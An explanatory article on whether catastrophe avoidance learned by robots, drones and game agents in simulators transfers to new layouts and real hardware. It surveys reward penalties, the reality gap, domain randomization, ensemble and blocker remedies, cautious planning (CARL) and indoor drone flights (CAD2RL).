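# Transfer of catastrophe avoidance learned in simulation to real-world deployment

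## Learning to avoid disasters in a simulator: the basic ideas

Engineers often train the control software of robots, drones and self-driving cars in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, before using it on a real machine. There the software learns, among other things, to keep clear of walls, stay upright and stay out of floodwater. A simulated crash damages nothing, so the software can go through thousands of them. Researchers in machine learning, robotics, aviation and road safety have studied whether avoidance learned this way still works in the real world, where the ground, the sensors and the situations differ from the simulated ones.

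The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that picks the action is the policy, usually a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise its expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

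where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A catastrophe is an outcome that must not happen once the machine is in use. This formula accounts for catastrophes only through the reward, and the designer has to include them there.

### Why the learner has to crash

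The direct way to teach a program to avoid disasters is a catastrophe penalty, a large negative reward such as −100 for a crash. The designer can also end the episode at the crash, so that the program loses whatever reward it would have received afterwards. This can have much the same effect. If a robot receives 1 point per step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, an endless future is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points, so ending the episode is about as bad as a penalty of 100.

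Ending the episode deters crashes only when the policy can expect more reward from continuing, though. Suppose the task subtracts 1 point for every step until the robot reaches its goal. A robot far from the goal then loses fewer points by crashing at once, so training will push the policy towards crashing. This kind of caution can also be accidental. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that a game-playing program rewarded for novelty learns to avoid death only because restarting the level is "boring" to it. The same program would earn reward for dying if death led somewhere new.

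With either method, the program has to crash before it can learn not to, because the −100 reward has no effect on the policy until an episode contains it. *Trial without Error* (2017) tests having humans block an agent's dangerous actions, and compares this with an agent that nobody blocks but that receives a huge negative reward for each catastrophe. The unblocked agent cannot avoid catastrophes entirely, because it has to try catastrophic actions to learn that they are bad. With a large enough penalty, its rate of catastrophes should ideally fall quickly towards zero.

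One crash is rarely enough for a program to estimate how risky a manoeuvre is. If a manoeuvre ends in a crash once in 200 attempts on average, a program that tries it 100 times has a 61% chance of never crashing, and it would then rate the manoeuvre as safe. A usable estimate takes roughly a thousand attempts, which would produce about five crashes.

Some common algorithms also have to keep crashing during training, or they stop avoiding crashes. The deep Q-network, a widely used method that estimates the long-run value of each action, trains on a stored window of recent experience. As the program gets better at avoiding a danger, its old crashes drop out of that window, its value estimates near the danger rise again, and the crashes return. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports this pattern even on toy problems. It adds a second network that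 estimates the probability of an approaching catastrophe and lowers the value of actions accordingly. With that addition, agents on the toy problems learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely.

Crashing a real machine during training costs money in repairs and could injure someone. Real trials are also slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a small real robot took 65 hours to develop the ability to navigate without collisions. The experiment used artificial evolution, a relative of reinforcement learning that breeds controllers over many generations and favours the better ones. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved much the same skill in simulation, where a run took about 40 minutes on a workstation of the time (*Noise and The Reality Gap*).

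The obvious way to learn about disasters safely is to have them in a simulator. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, proposed that agents learn about danger in simulation and then explore conservatively in the real world. It added that many complex situations cannot be simulated perfectly and that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary. *Go-Explore* (2019), which presents a search algorithm for problems where reward is hard to find, suggests deliberately searching for a diverse set of simulated catastrophes before transferring a robot's policy to the real world.

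### The reality gap: fidelity and coverage

Learning to avoid disasters in a simulator assumes that the simulated disasters resemble real ones. The reality gap is roboticists' name for the differences between a simulator and the real world that can change how a trained policy behaves. Jakobi attributed the gap to the fact that every simulator models only some features of the world, and models those inaccurately. This distinction matters for avoidance, so it helps to have a term for each side. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces a given part of reality, such as tyre grip, impact forces or camera images. Coverage is how much of the range of real situations and hazards appears in simulated training.

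A delivery robot that practised on simulated stairs with too much grip has a fidelity problem, because the simulator included the hazard but modelled it inaccurately. If the simulator had no stairs, the robot has a coverage problem, which better friction modelling will not fix.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), lists many causes of the gap between simulation and reality. Contact between objects is among the worst. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. To run fast, simulators instead use contact at single points, simplified friction and idealized springs. Simulated people tend to follow predefined motion patterns, which real people do not. Simulated cameras may omit lens flare and other distortions. Simulators rarely model batteries, although a real battery's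 voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors.

Poor fidelity and gaps in coverage can overlap, as with the battery. Leaving it out makes the simulated motors too strong, which is poor fidelity. It also means the robot never runs out of strength halfway up a slope during training, which is a gap in coverage.

The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between the return a given policy earns in the simulator and the return it earns in reality, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. The distinction is useful because a policy can perform well despite an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the inaccuracies. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore treat a small performance gap, not a perfect simulator, as the goal. However, the performance gap can hide catastrophes because it is based on average returns. A policy that does as well as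 predicted on a thousand dry roads but wrecks the car on one flooded road can still show a small performance gap, unless the return penalizes the loss of the car very heavily. The survey's formula for the gap in physics has the same weakness, since it averages the simulator's errors over the states that the real machine visits. Floods are rare, so a simulator that models them completely wrong can still score well.

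Training in a simulator tends to produce controllers that exploit the simulator's errors. The 1995 experiment by Jakobi and colleagues is a clear early case. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors, in a 50 cm square arena with four cardboard cylinders. The score had no crash penalty, but it rewarded speed and straight travel, and a robot in a cluttered arena has to avoid obstacles to achieve either. The team evolved controllers in simulation five times with no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, five times with the noise level measured on the real robot, and five times with double that level. They then loaded the controllers onto the real Khepera.

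One controller from the noiseless simulator always turned exactly ninety degrees, so in simulation it circled the room forever without touching anything. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees. Its controller was also "blind" on one side, which had not mattered in simulation, and it ended up hitting objects. Too much noise also caused failures. In a companion task, steering towards a lamp, a controller from the double-noise simulator had come to depend on random sensor noise to drive it forward. In the real world, where there was less noise, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

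On the team's ten-point scale for how well real behaviour matched simulated behaviour, the obstacle avoiders averaged 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with realistic noise and 6.8 with doubled noise. This evidence is modest because the researchers scored the behaviour by eye, tested five controllers per condition, and noted that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. The controllers that failed were good at the problem they had trained on, but it differed slightly from the real one.

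### How a wrong crash probability defeats a correct penalty

A small calculation shows why fidelity matters even when the designer has chosen the penalty well. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that gains 1 point, and that a crash costs 100 points, which is a fair measure of how bad the crash would be. If the shortcut leads to a crash with probability $p$, its expected value is

$$1-100\,p$$

The simulated floor has slightly more grip than the real one, so the shortcut has only a 0.5% chance of causing a crash. The expected loss from crashing is 0.5 points, which still leaves an average gain of half a point, and a well-trained policy takes the shortcut. On the real floor, the crash chance is 5% and the expected loss is 5 points, so the robot loses an average of 4 points by taking the shortcut. The policy still takes it because its training never included the real floor.

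The penalty was right, and the learning produced a policy that was optimal for the simulator. The error was in the simulator's crash chance for the shortcut, which was on the wrong side of the 1% break-even point.

A designer who suspects such errors can raise the penalty. A penalty above 200 makes the policy refuse the shortcut even at the simulated risk of 0.5%. But where the simulator is accurate, a higher penalty can make the robot too cautious. With a penalty of 250, it gives up every 1-point gain that carries more than a 0.4% risk, including many that are worth taking. Raising the penalty also has no effect when the problem is poor coverage rather than poor fidelity, because a hazard missing from the simulator has a $p$ of zero in training. Designers can make a rare danger more frequent in training than it is in life, and theorists can bound a policy's real-world losses if they know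 how far the simulator errs, but these remedies require someone to have thought of the danger or measured the error.

### Fitting the simulator or varying it

The traditional way to address the reality gap, called system identification, is to measure the real machine and tune the simulator until the two match. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as time-consuming and error-prone, and point out that even a well-tuned simulator lacks effects such as play between gears and mechanical wear.

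Domain randomization takes the opposite approach. Instead of one carefully fitted simulator, the policy trains in a great many, with randomly varied appearance or physics, so that it cannot depend on the details of any one of them. Let $\mu$ stand for the simulator's settings, such as masses, friction and sensor noise, and let $\rho$ be the distribution from which the designer draws them. Training then maximizes the average return over simulators:

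$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\left[\,J_{\mu}(\pi)\,\right]$$

The training program draws a new $\mu$ at the start of each episode, runs the episode in that version of the world, and then updates the policy.

The idea of randomizing a simulation predates deep learning. In 1997, Jakobi proposed varying every aspect of a simulation at random from trial to trial, so that evolving controllers could not rely on its accidental features. Tobin and colleagues randomized the textures, lights and camera positions in simulated camera images, in the hope that the network would treat a real image as one more variation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to the simulation's physics.

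The experiment by Peng's group shows how much randomizing the simulator can help. A robot arm had to push a puck to a random spot on a table. The researchers varied 95 parameters in simulation, some of them widely: the mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its nominal value, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. Training used about 100 million time steps, which took eight hours on a 100-core cluster. A real arm would have needed more than six weeks of uninterrupted pushing. The team then ran the policies on the real arm without further training, which is known as zero-shot transfer. A network trained without randomization failed in all ten trials. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. A network with memory, which can infer the puck's properties from how it has moved so far, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, close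 to its 91% in simulation. It did just as well after the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

Which simulator settings they varied mattered as much as how much they varied them. The success rate of the network with memory fell to 25% when they left out the random sensor noise, and to 29% when they fixed the time between actions. Fixing the masses lowered it less, to 64%.

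Under domain randomization, the shortcut's value for a policy that cannot tell simulator versions apart is 1 minus 100 times the *average* crash chance across versions. If the designer varies floor grip so that the crash chance is spread evenly from 0 to 1%, the average is 0.5% and the policy still takes the shortcut. If the range extends to 10%, the average is 5% and the policy learns to go around. A policy with memory can do better than either, because it can infer the grip from the machine's first movements and take the shortcut only on floors with good grip. Randomization therefore protects against fidelity errors when the range includes the real conditions and gives the dangerous versions enough weight. However, as Jakobi described, with too much variation reliable controllers stop emerging at all. Randomization also does little for coverage by itself, since varying the properties of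 a dry road does not add floodwater to the simulator.

In current practice, engineers combine the two approaches. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that they usually build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it before randomizing around it. Peng's group, which calibrated very little, is a partial exception. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues describes a similar procedure, in which engineers reduce the gap between simulator and reality as far as possible, train the policy to cope with what remains, test it on the real machine, then correct the simulator and train again. The survey credits simulator training with four-legged robots that walk over difficult terrain, robot hands that manipulate objects and racing drones that beat human champions, but it lists contact, deformable objects and realistic camera images among the unsolved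 problems. Aljalbout and colleagues are not sure that simulation will remain a major tool of robotics.

### Why a successful transfer may say little about avoidance

Those achievements are evidence that skills transfer. They are weaker evidence than they seem that the avoidance involved also transferred, even though a drone must avoid some collisions with gates to win a race.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robots that handle objects over many steps, warn that a policy may transfer its success at a task together with an invalid safety assumption. A success rate would not reveal the failures they describe. On real hardware, a robot may still put objects in the right place but exceed the force limits it kept to in simulation. It may still avoid collisions but lose the margin it would need to recover from a mistake. Or it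 may finish the task while its safety interventions come too late.

The puck experiment was not meant to test safety, but it shows how a reward can fail to account for damage. A trial counted as a success if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target. One strategy that emerged in training was to press down on one side of the puck, tip it up and slide it into place. This is harmless with a puck, but the reward would have been the same if the object had been fragile. Average accuracy can also hide large errors. The object detector that Tobin and colleagues trained on random images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for the arm to grasp them. For one shape, a partly hidden tetrahedron, the mean error was 3.2 cm with a spread of 5.8 cm. An occasional large miss is tolerable when a robot only has to pick up blocks, but the same miss next to a person's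 hand could injure them.

Tests can be designed to catch unsafe behavior even when the robot completes its task. Kim and colleagues describe an evaluation that ends a trial and counts it as a failure if contact force stays above 30 newtons for three consecutive steps, even if the robot has done what it was asked to do. They also want tests to distinguish safe success from unsafe success, and to give credit for safe failure, where a robot notices trouble early and stops without harm. These tests still can't show whether a robot avoids a hazard that never occurs in its trials, such as stairs.

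A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it sounds when the trials are few. Suppose a robot completes ten real trials with no failure, and suppose its true failure rate is $p$ per trial, with the trials independent of each other. The chance of a clean run of ten is $(1-p)^{10}$. The usual 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

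Ten trials without failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it shrinks slowly as trials accumulate.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The shortcut's real crash chance is 5%, so ten test runs would pass without a crash 60% of the time, and the robot would look safe. To establish that the crash chance is below the break-even 1%, the engineers would need 299 runs in a row without a crash. By the same arithmetic, the network that failed all ten of its pushing trials could have had a true success rate of up to 26%.

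These bounds hold only for conditions like those of the trials. Three hundred runs without a failure on dry floors do not bound the failure rate on wet floors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that systematically testing situations in which a robot may hurt people is neither ethical nor legal, so nobody can collect the real-world trials needed for the worst hazards. Developers therefore use simulators for testing as well as training, but safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail to transfer when the systems leave the laboratory.

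## Lava in grid worlds and CoinRun: known dangers in new layouts

The simplest way to test coverage alone is to change only the layout of the scene and keep the rules and the danger the same. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) did this with a toy lava world in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They trained and tested agents in the same simulator, so a fidelity error cannot explain any failure. DeepMind (2017) had already shown that in the extreme case of a single training layout, an agent ran straight into the lava once the lava moved. Kenton's team varied the number of training layouts to find out how much training on more layouts would help.

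Each world in the experiment is a 5 × 5 grid with walls, one lava cell and one goal cell. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and stepping on the lava gives −1, and either ends the episode. An agent that does neither within 50 steps gets zero. The agent's input shows the whole grid in the easier version and a 3 × 3 view in the harder one, where the agent has to move around to uncover the rest.

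The team trained deep Q-networks on between 1 and 1,000 layouts, then tested them, with no further learning, once on each of a set of new layouts generated by the same random process. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, but entering the lava did not.

Agents that played almost perfectly on 1,000 training layouts still entered the lava in some new ones. When they missed the goal, they often ended up in the lava instead of running out of time. The paper plots the catastrophe rates but doesn't print the numbers. The chart axes are marked up to 9% for the four main methods and up to 12% for all six, so the worst rates are roughly one unseen layout in ten.

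Training lasted a million episodes, so an agent with 1,000 layouts played each one about a thousand times. That is enough repetition for a network to learn the right moves for each layout without learning to avoid lava in general. More layouts help. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on similar grids in which a different algorithm generalized perfectly after training on 10,000 layouts, though that is a lot of practice for a world of 25 cells. Kenton and colleagues' own result is also early and comes from small networks, so it is weak evidence of how often a modern system would make the same mistake.

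### Averaging nine networks and blocking dangerous moves

The team's first remedy was an ensemble, a group of networks that share one task. They trained nine Q-networks independently from different random starting points and averaged the nine value estimates for each action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}Q_i(s,a)$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. Networks with different starting points tend to make different mistakes on an unfamiliar layout, so averaging limits the effect of any one network's mistake. If eight networks value a step into the lava at −0.9 and the ninth wrongly values it at +0.8, the average is about −0.7, and the agent steps elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues show a real example in which one of the nine networks, used alone, would have sent the agent into the lava. Averaging cannot help when most of the networks make the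 same mistake.

The second remedy was a blocker, a separate network that classifies actions as catastrophic or safe. The blocker in *Trial without Error* learned from human interventions, but this one learns from the agent's own catastrophes in simulation. During training, the program stores each state-action pair with a label for whether it led into lava, and the blocker learns to predict the label. In a new layout, the agent proposes its highest-valued action, and the blocker rejects it if the predicted chance of catastrophe is above 50%. After a rejection, the agent proposes its next-best action. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

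Both remedies reduced catastrophes, even with few training layouts, but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with a blocker solved fewer new layouts than agents without one. The team suspected that false alarms were stopping agents that were in no danger. However, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, where part of the team worked, later reported that the modifications did not reduce the share of layouts solved (OATML, 2019). Stopping is always safe in this world, so a false alarm only leaves a layout unsolved, whereas a car that stops on a motorway may not be safe.

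### CoinRun and the jump that comes too early

The Oxford researchers then tried a harder game, CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin through program-generated levels. They trained groups of five agents on between 10 and 200 levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. These training sets are small for CoinRun. In OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which introduced the game, the agents trained on 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply.

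In CoinRun, averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML attributes this partly to timing. In the grid world, the fatal action comes one step before the lava. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the character cannot change course in mid-air, so the catastrophe becomes unavoidable several steps before it happens.

The group suspects that averaging can even make such jumps worse. One agent might have learned to jump early and another to take a longer run-up, and either plan would clear the lava. An ensemble that averages at every step can switch between the two plans and jump at a point that works for neither. Switching does no harm in the grid world because it has no momentum.

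The grid world's blocker also has trouble with delayed catastrophes. It learned to flag the action immediately before the catastrophe. In CoinRun, that would be whatever button the agent pressed just before landing, and the take-off would be labelled "safe". Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their blocker does not help against actions that make a catastrophe inevitable many steps later.

The five agents' value estimates gave some warning of catastrophes. The researchers tested whether the average of these estimates, combined with their standard deviation (a measure of how much they disagreed), could predict a catastrophe within the next step or the next ten steps, so that a human could take over. With 10 training levels and a one-step window, including the standard deviation gave better predictions than the average alone. It helped less with the ten-step window, and less with 200 training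 levels. Catastrophes were also much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

A one-step warning comes too late for a jump that takes five steps, because a human who took over just before landing could not steer the character either. A ten-step warning would cover the take-off, but predictions were worse over that window. A detector could also raise too many false alarms. If one level in ten ends in catastrophe and a level lasts 100 steps, one step in a thousand is fatal. A detector that gives a false alarm on 5% of safe steps would then call the human about 50 times for every real danger.

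Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that an agent that asks for help when it is uncertain can ask too late. Their agent trained on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the far right, then played levels where the coin could be anywhere. When it was uncertain which action to take, it could ask an expert program for help. It made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It did significantly better when it asked at random moments instead.

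The team's analysis suggests that the network had no internal representation of the coin, because running right had always been enough to earn the reward. Missing a coin is not a catastrophe, and when lava kills the character in training, detecting it helps the network earn reward. But the result is a reason for caution about relying on uncertainty to detect hazards that were irrelevant or absent in training. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), provides a benchmark for deciding when to hand control to an expert with whom the agent could not practise beforehand.

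### CARL: planning cautiously in a new environment

Kenton's agents could not learn during the test. In *Cautious Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) let the agent keep learning in the new environment but make it careful while it learns. They compare it to someone driving a rental car for the first time, who goes slowly and takes wide turns until the car feels familiar.

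The CARL method first trains in many simulated source environments that differ in some hidden property, such as the width of a car. Several networks, five in most tasks, each learn to predict the next state and the chance that it is catastrophic. The networks are not given the car's width, so their predictions have to allow for a range of widths.

In the new environment, CARL chooses each action by planning. In the driving task, it generates 400 candidate sequences of 25 actions, uses the networks to simulate where each might lead, and keeps refining the best candidates. It then carries out only the first action of the winning sequence and plans again from the new state. CARL also adds what happened to its training data, so its predictions gradually adapt to the new car. The score of a sequence $A$ is

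$$R_\lambda(A)=R(A)-\lambda\,g(A)$$

where $R(A)$ is the average predicted reward and $g(A)$ measures the predicted danger. At each step of the sequence, CARL computes the share of networks that put the chance of catastrophe above 50%, and $g(A)$ is the sum of these shares. The weight $\lambda$ is enormous. If one network out of five flags one step, the sequence loses at least 10,000 points, while reaching the goal in the driving task earns a bonus of 100.

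CARL can reject a plan if just one network predicts a catastrophe, as long as a safer plan is available. Kenton's ensemble averages nine value estimates, so eight high estimates can outweigh a low one that correctly reflects the danger. Some methods for real robots instead penalize disagreement between simulated versions of the physics. Planning 25 steps ahead should also help CARL with delayed catastrophes, since the plan would include a jump's landing as well as its take-off. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test CARL on CoinRun.

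They tested it on four tasks, all of them simulated. No test used real hardware.

| Task | Source environments | Hardest new environment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | Length 2.5 | Pole falls or cart leaves the rail |
| Turning a corner in a small car | Car width 0.05 to 0.10 | Width 0.20 | Car touches the edge of the road |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | Size 0.029 | Hand drops a ball |
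| Running with a two-legged "half-cheetah" | One of several joints disabled | A different joint disabled | Head touches the floor |

CARL is best compared with the same kind of planner without the caution. With the widest car, that planner and the other rival methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every round. CARL hit it much less often, improved as it adapted, and was the only method to complete the turn. It drove more slowly and swung wider. In the hand task, CARL dropped the balls less often than the planner without the caution at every size tested.

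The paper charts failure counts out of a possible 30 for the pole and the car and 450 for the hand. With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in almost every episode, and CARL mostly just delayed the fall. A second version of CARL, which had no catastrophe labels and judged plans by the worst half of their predicted rewards, dropped the balls more often than the incautious planner. This suggests that CARL's advantage depends on catastrophe labels from the source environments.

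More caution did not always reduce crashes. When the team lowered the threshold for a network's warning from 50% to 25%, the car often refused to make the turn, and sometimes it then ran into other edges of the road, which it had never encountered in training. CARL also has to adapt in the environment where crashes matter, so if it adapted on a real street, any collisions it failed to avoid would be real.

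### Later tests on unseen environments

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the same question with newer algorithms, and so far avoidance still generalizes poorly unless something is added to the policy. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) trained a simulated car on five tasks and tested it on fifteen more. The obstacle stayed in the same place, while the start, the goal or both moved by a fixed distance from one task to the next. Most algorithms did poorly, including some designed to generalize, and the better ones improved markedly without the obstacle. These tasks are harder than Kenton's in one respect, because the new positions lie outside the range of the training positions.

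Learned avoidance can also fail when there are more obstacles or more traffic than in training. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), groups of three simulated robots learned to move among a few obstacles. As the number of robots grew, a method that builds the safety limits into the controller kept them safe, but the other learned methods did not.

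In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding a safety layer to a learned driving policy also reduced collisions on simulated road layouts outside the main benchmark. The collision rate fell from 11.76% to 0.34% on a highway and from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection. The paper presents this as a stress test and does not claim that the layer would transfer everywhere.

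A low collision rate can be misleading by itself. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to anticipate danger, one comparison method had a catastrophe rate of only 2% on new maps because the car barely moved. The vision-language method's clearest gain came with merging traffic, where the danger is visible several steps ahead, but some of its other improvements were not statistically significant. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to CARL's approach because its agent works out where the obstacles are during the test. The agent learns this from the penalties it receives, so it has to make some mistakes first.

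The most detailed recent test of delayed harm is *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), which trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes, under a safety constraint that limited expected accumulated cost. Each policy trained on one patient and then treated nine others, whose bodies responded differently. Seven algorithms kept the training patient's blood glucose in the target range 83 to 89% of the time, but that share fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients. The eighth performed badly on both the training patient and the new ones.

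As with the CoinRun jump, a bad insulin dose does its damage later, especially when earlier doses are still acting. A simple safety rule based on current readings often made things worse. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then responded with food, which pushed glucose up again. Kwon and colleagues added a shield that forecasts the glucose curve for each of the policy's preferred actions. The shield discourages any action that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin above the clinical limit of 70. With the shield, time in the target range rose by up to 14 points.

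They also prove a guarantee for the lower limit. If the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than the margin with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then an action that the shield permits keeps glucose above 70 with at least that probability. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the forecast rather than on the policy, and an unannounced meal or acute stress can make the forecast wrong. The forecaster learned from data from the same simulator that produced the test patients, so its accuracy on real patients is unknown.

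## An indoor drone trained only on simulated collisions

CARL and the grid-world agents were tested only in simulation. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, ran an early test of the same idea on real hardware. They trained a policy to fly indoors using only simulated images and collisions, then used it to fly a real drone. The policy received images from one ordinary colour camera, with no depth sensor and no map.

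### Trying every direction from the same spot

Sadeghi and Levine built twelve hallways by hand in a 3D modelling program, with straight and circular stretches, junctions and side rooms. They used nine for training and three for testing. They randomized the wall textures (wood, metal, carpet, stone, glass and others) and the position and direction of the lights, and varied the furniture, which is domain randomization applied to appearance. The images were far from photorealistic, but a network that has to cope with carpeted walls and strange lighting cannot rely on colour or texture to find a wall, so it has to use the geometry of the scene.

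The policy divides each camera image into a 41 × 41 grid and treats each of the 1,681 cells as a possible flight direction. The drone flies at a constant speed towards the part of the scene in the chosen cell, so it can't keep its collision count low by barely moving, the way the car in one of the driving studies did.

Training began with free-space prediction, in which the network learned to predict, for each cell, whether a straight line one metre long in that direction would hit an obstacle. The simulator supplied the correct answers. This gives the drone a reasonable starting policy, but a metre of free space is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A drone with plenty of space in front of it can still be flying into a narrow dead end, and a drone less than a metre from an obstacle can have time to steer around it.

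The network then learned from simulated collisions. The program put the drone at a random spot, tried all 1,681 directions from there, and after each one followed the current policy for a few more steps to see whether the drone hit anything. The reward at each step was

$$r_t=\min\left(1,\;\frac{d_t-w}{d_0-w}\right)$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $w$ is the drone's radius and $d_0$ is a small threshold distance. The reward is 1 when the drone is well clear of obstacles and falls to 0 as it touches one. A collision earns zero and ends the episode. There is no separate catastrophe penalty, but ending the episode is enough of a deterrent here because every safe step earns something.

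The network learned from these trials to predict the total reward for each direction, and the drone flew towards the cell with the highest predicted reward. Each trial ran for only five steps to save computing time.

This training would be impractical on a real drone. The drone would have to return to exactly the same position 1,681 times for each training image, and it would crash into a wall on many of those attempts.

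### Real flights in two Berkeley buildings

Sadeghi and Levine flew Parrot Bebop drones in two buildings at the University of California, Berkeley. The Cory Hall route was about 3 m wide, with three turns and two junctions. The route in Sutardja Dai Hall (SDH) was about 2 m wide, with one turn and one junction, and it had glossy, featureless walls and stronger air currents. They also flew both routes with a baseline policy that had only the free-space training.

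| Building | Policy | Distance flown | Collisions | Average distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cory Hall | Free-space baseline | 162.5 m | 13 | 12.5 m |
| Cory Hall | CAD2RL | 163.8 m | 6 | 27.3 m |
| SDH | Free-space baseline | 53.5 m | 7 | 7.6 m |
| SDH | CAD2RL | 54.8 m | 4 | 13.7 m |

Across both buildings, CAD2RL collided 10 times in 219 m and the baseline collided 20 times in 216 m. The sample is small. If the policies were equally good and the collisions were independent, a difference at least this favourable to CAD2RL would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

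The baseline was also trained in simulation, so the comparison measures the benefit of learning from simulated collisions, not of simulation itself. Training on simulated collisions roughly halved the real collision rate of a policy that could already recognize free space. The flights did not include a policy trained on real images, so they do not test whether training in simulation is better or worse than training on real images.

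CAD2RL still hit something every two minutes in Cory Hall, though it had done far better in simulation. Before the real flights, Sadeghi and Levine tested it from 60 random starting points in a realistic 3D scan of a Cory Hall hallway that it had not trained on. In about 40% of those runs, it flew the maximum distance of 1.2 km without a collision. A drone that collides every 27 m on average would almost never get that far. The simulated and real tests used different routes and starting points, so they only roughly measure the performance gap, but the gap is clearly large. It is unclear from the real flights how many collisions came from misjudged images and how many from drift and air currents, which push a real drone off course.

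Sadeghi and Levine also flew the drone past several kinds of obstacle without measuring success rates. It flew through a window-like opening in a wall and through a narrow U-shaped maze of chairs and boards. When someone placed a chair in its path, it swerved past on the left. Although its training had included no stairs, it also flew halfway up a staircase, stopping at an altitude limit the researchers had set.

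Training had not included reflective doors either, and the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind the drone. The results for stairs and doors probably differ because of how each looks to a camera. Stairs look solid, with open space above them, so a policy that flies towards open space will climb, whereas a reflective door looks like open space itself. The random wall textures in training had included glass, but a glass texture on a simulated wall does not reproduce the reflection of a real hallway.

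### Random textures against a realistic scan

Sadeghi and Levine trained the free-space network on four sets of simulated images to find out how much the random textures and lighting mattered. One set had random textures and lighting in all nine training hallways. Two had fixed textures and lighting, one in three hallways and the other in nine. The fourth came from the realistic scan of Cory Hall. They tested each network on 620 real images from five hallways in Cory Hall and SDH, using a depth camera to determine which parts of each image were free space.

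The network trained on random textures and lighting did best. It beat the one trained on the realistic scan by a wide margin, even though the scan was of a hallway similar to those in the test.

However, this experiment tested how well the networks predicted free space, not how well they flew. Sadeghi and Levine chose this test because air currents and changing light make real flights noisy, so comparing four networks fairly would have taken a great many flights. In their real hallway flights, the baseline was a free-space network trained on random textures, the training method that did best in this experiment, yet it crashed twice as often as CAD2RL. Better free-space prediction may lead to fewer crashes, but the experiment did not measure that.

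The experiment is also better evidence for variety than against realism, because none of the four sets was both realistic and varied. Later studies of other robot tasks suggest that both can matter:

- *Variety.* In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid robot's success at walking tasks rose from 41% to 90% when the training images had random lighting and camera positions. Random lighting alone raised it to 87%. These tests took place in a simulator with altered lighting and camera views, so they measure robustness and not real-world transfer.
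- *Realism.* *RoboRender* (2026) found that random appearance helped real robots pick up and place objects but failed on tasks that needed more visual precision, such as opening things. Only policies trained on photorealistic generated video had any success at opening tasks.
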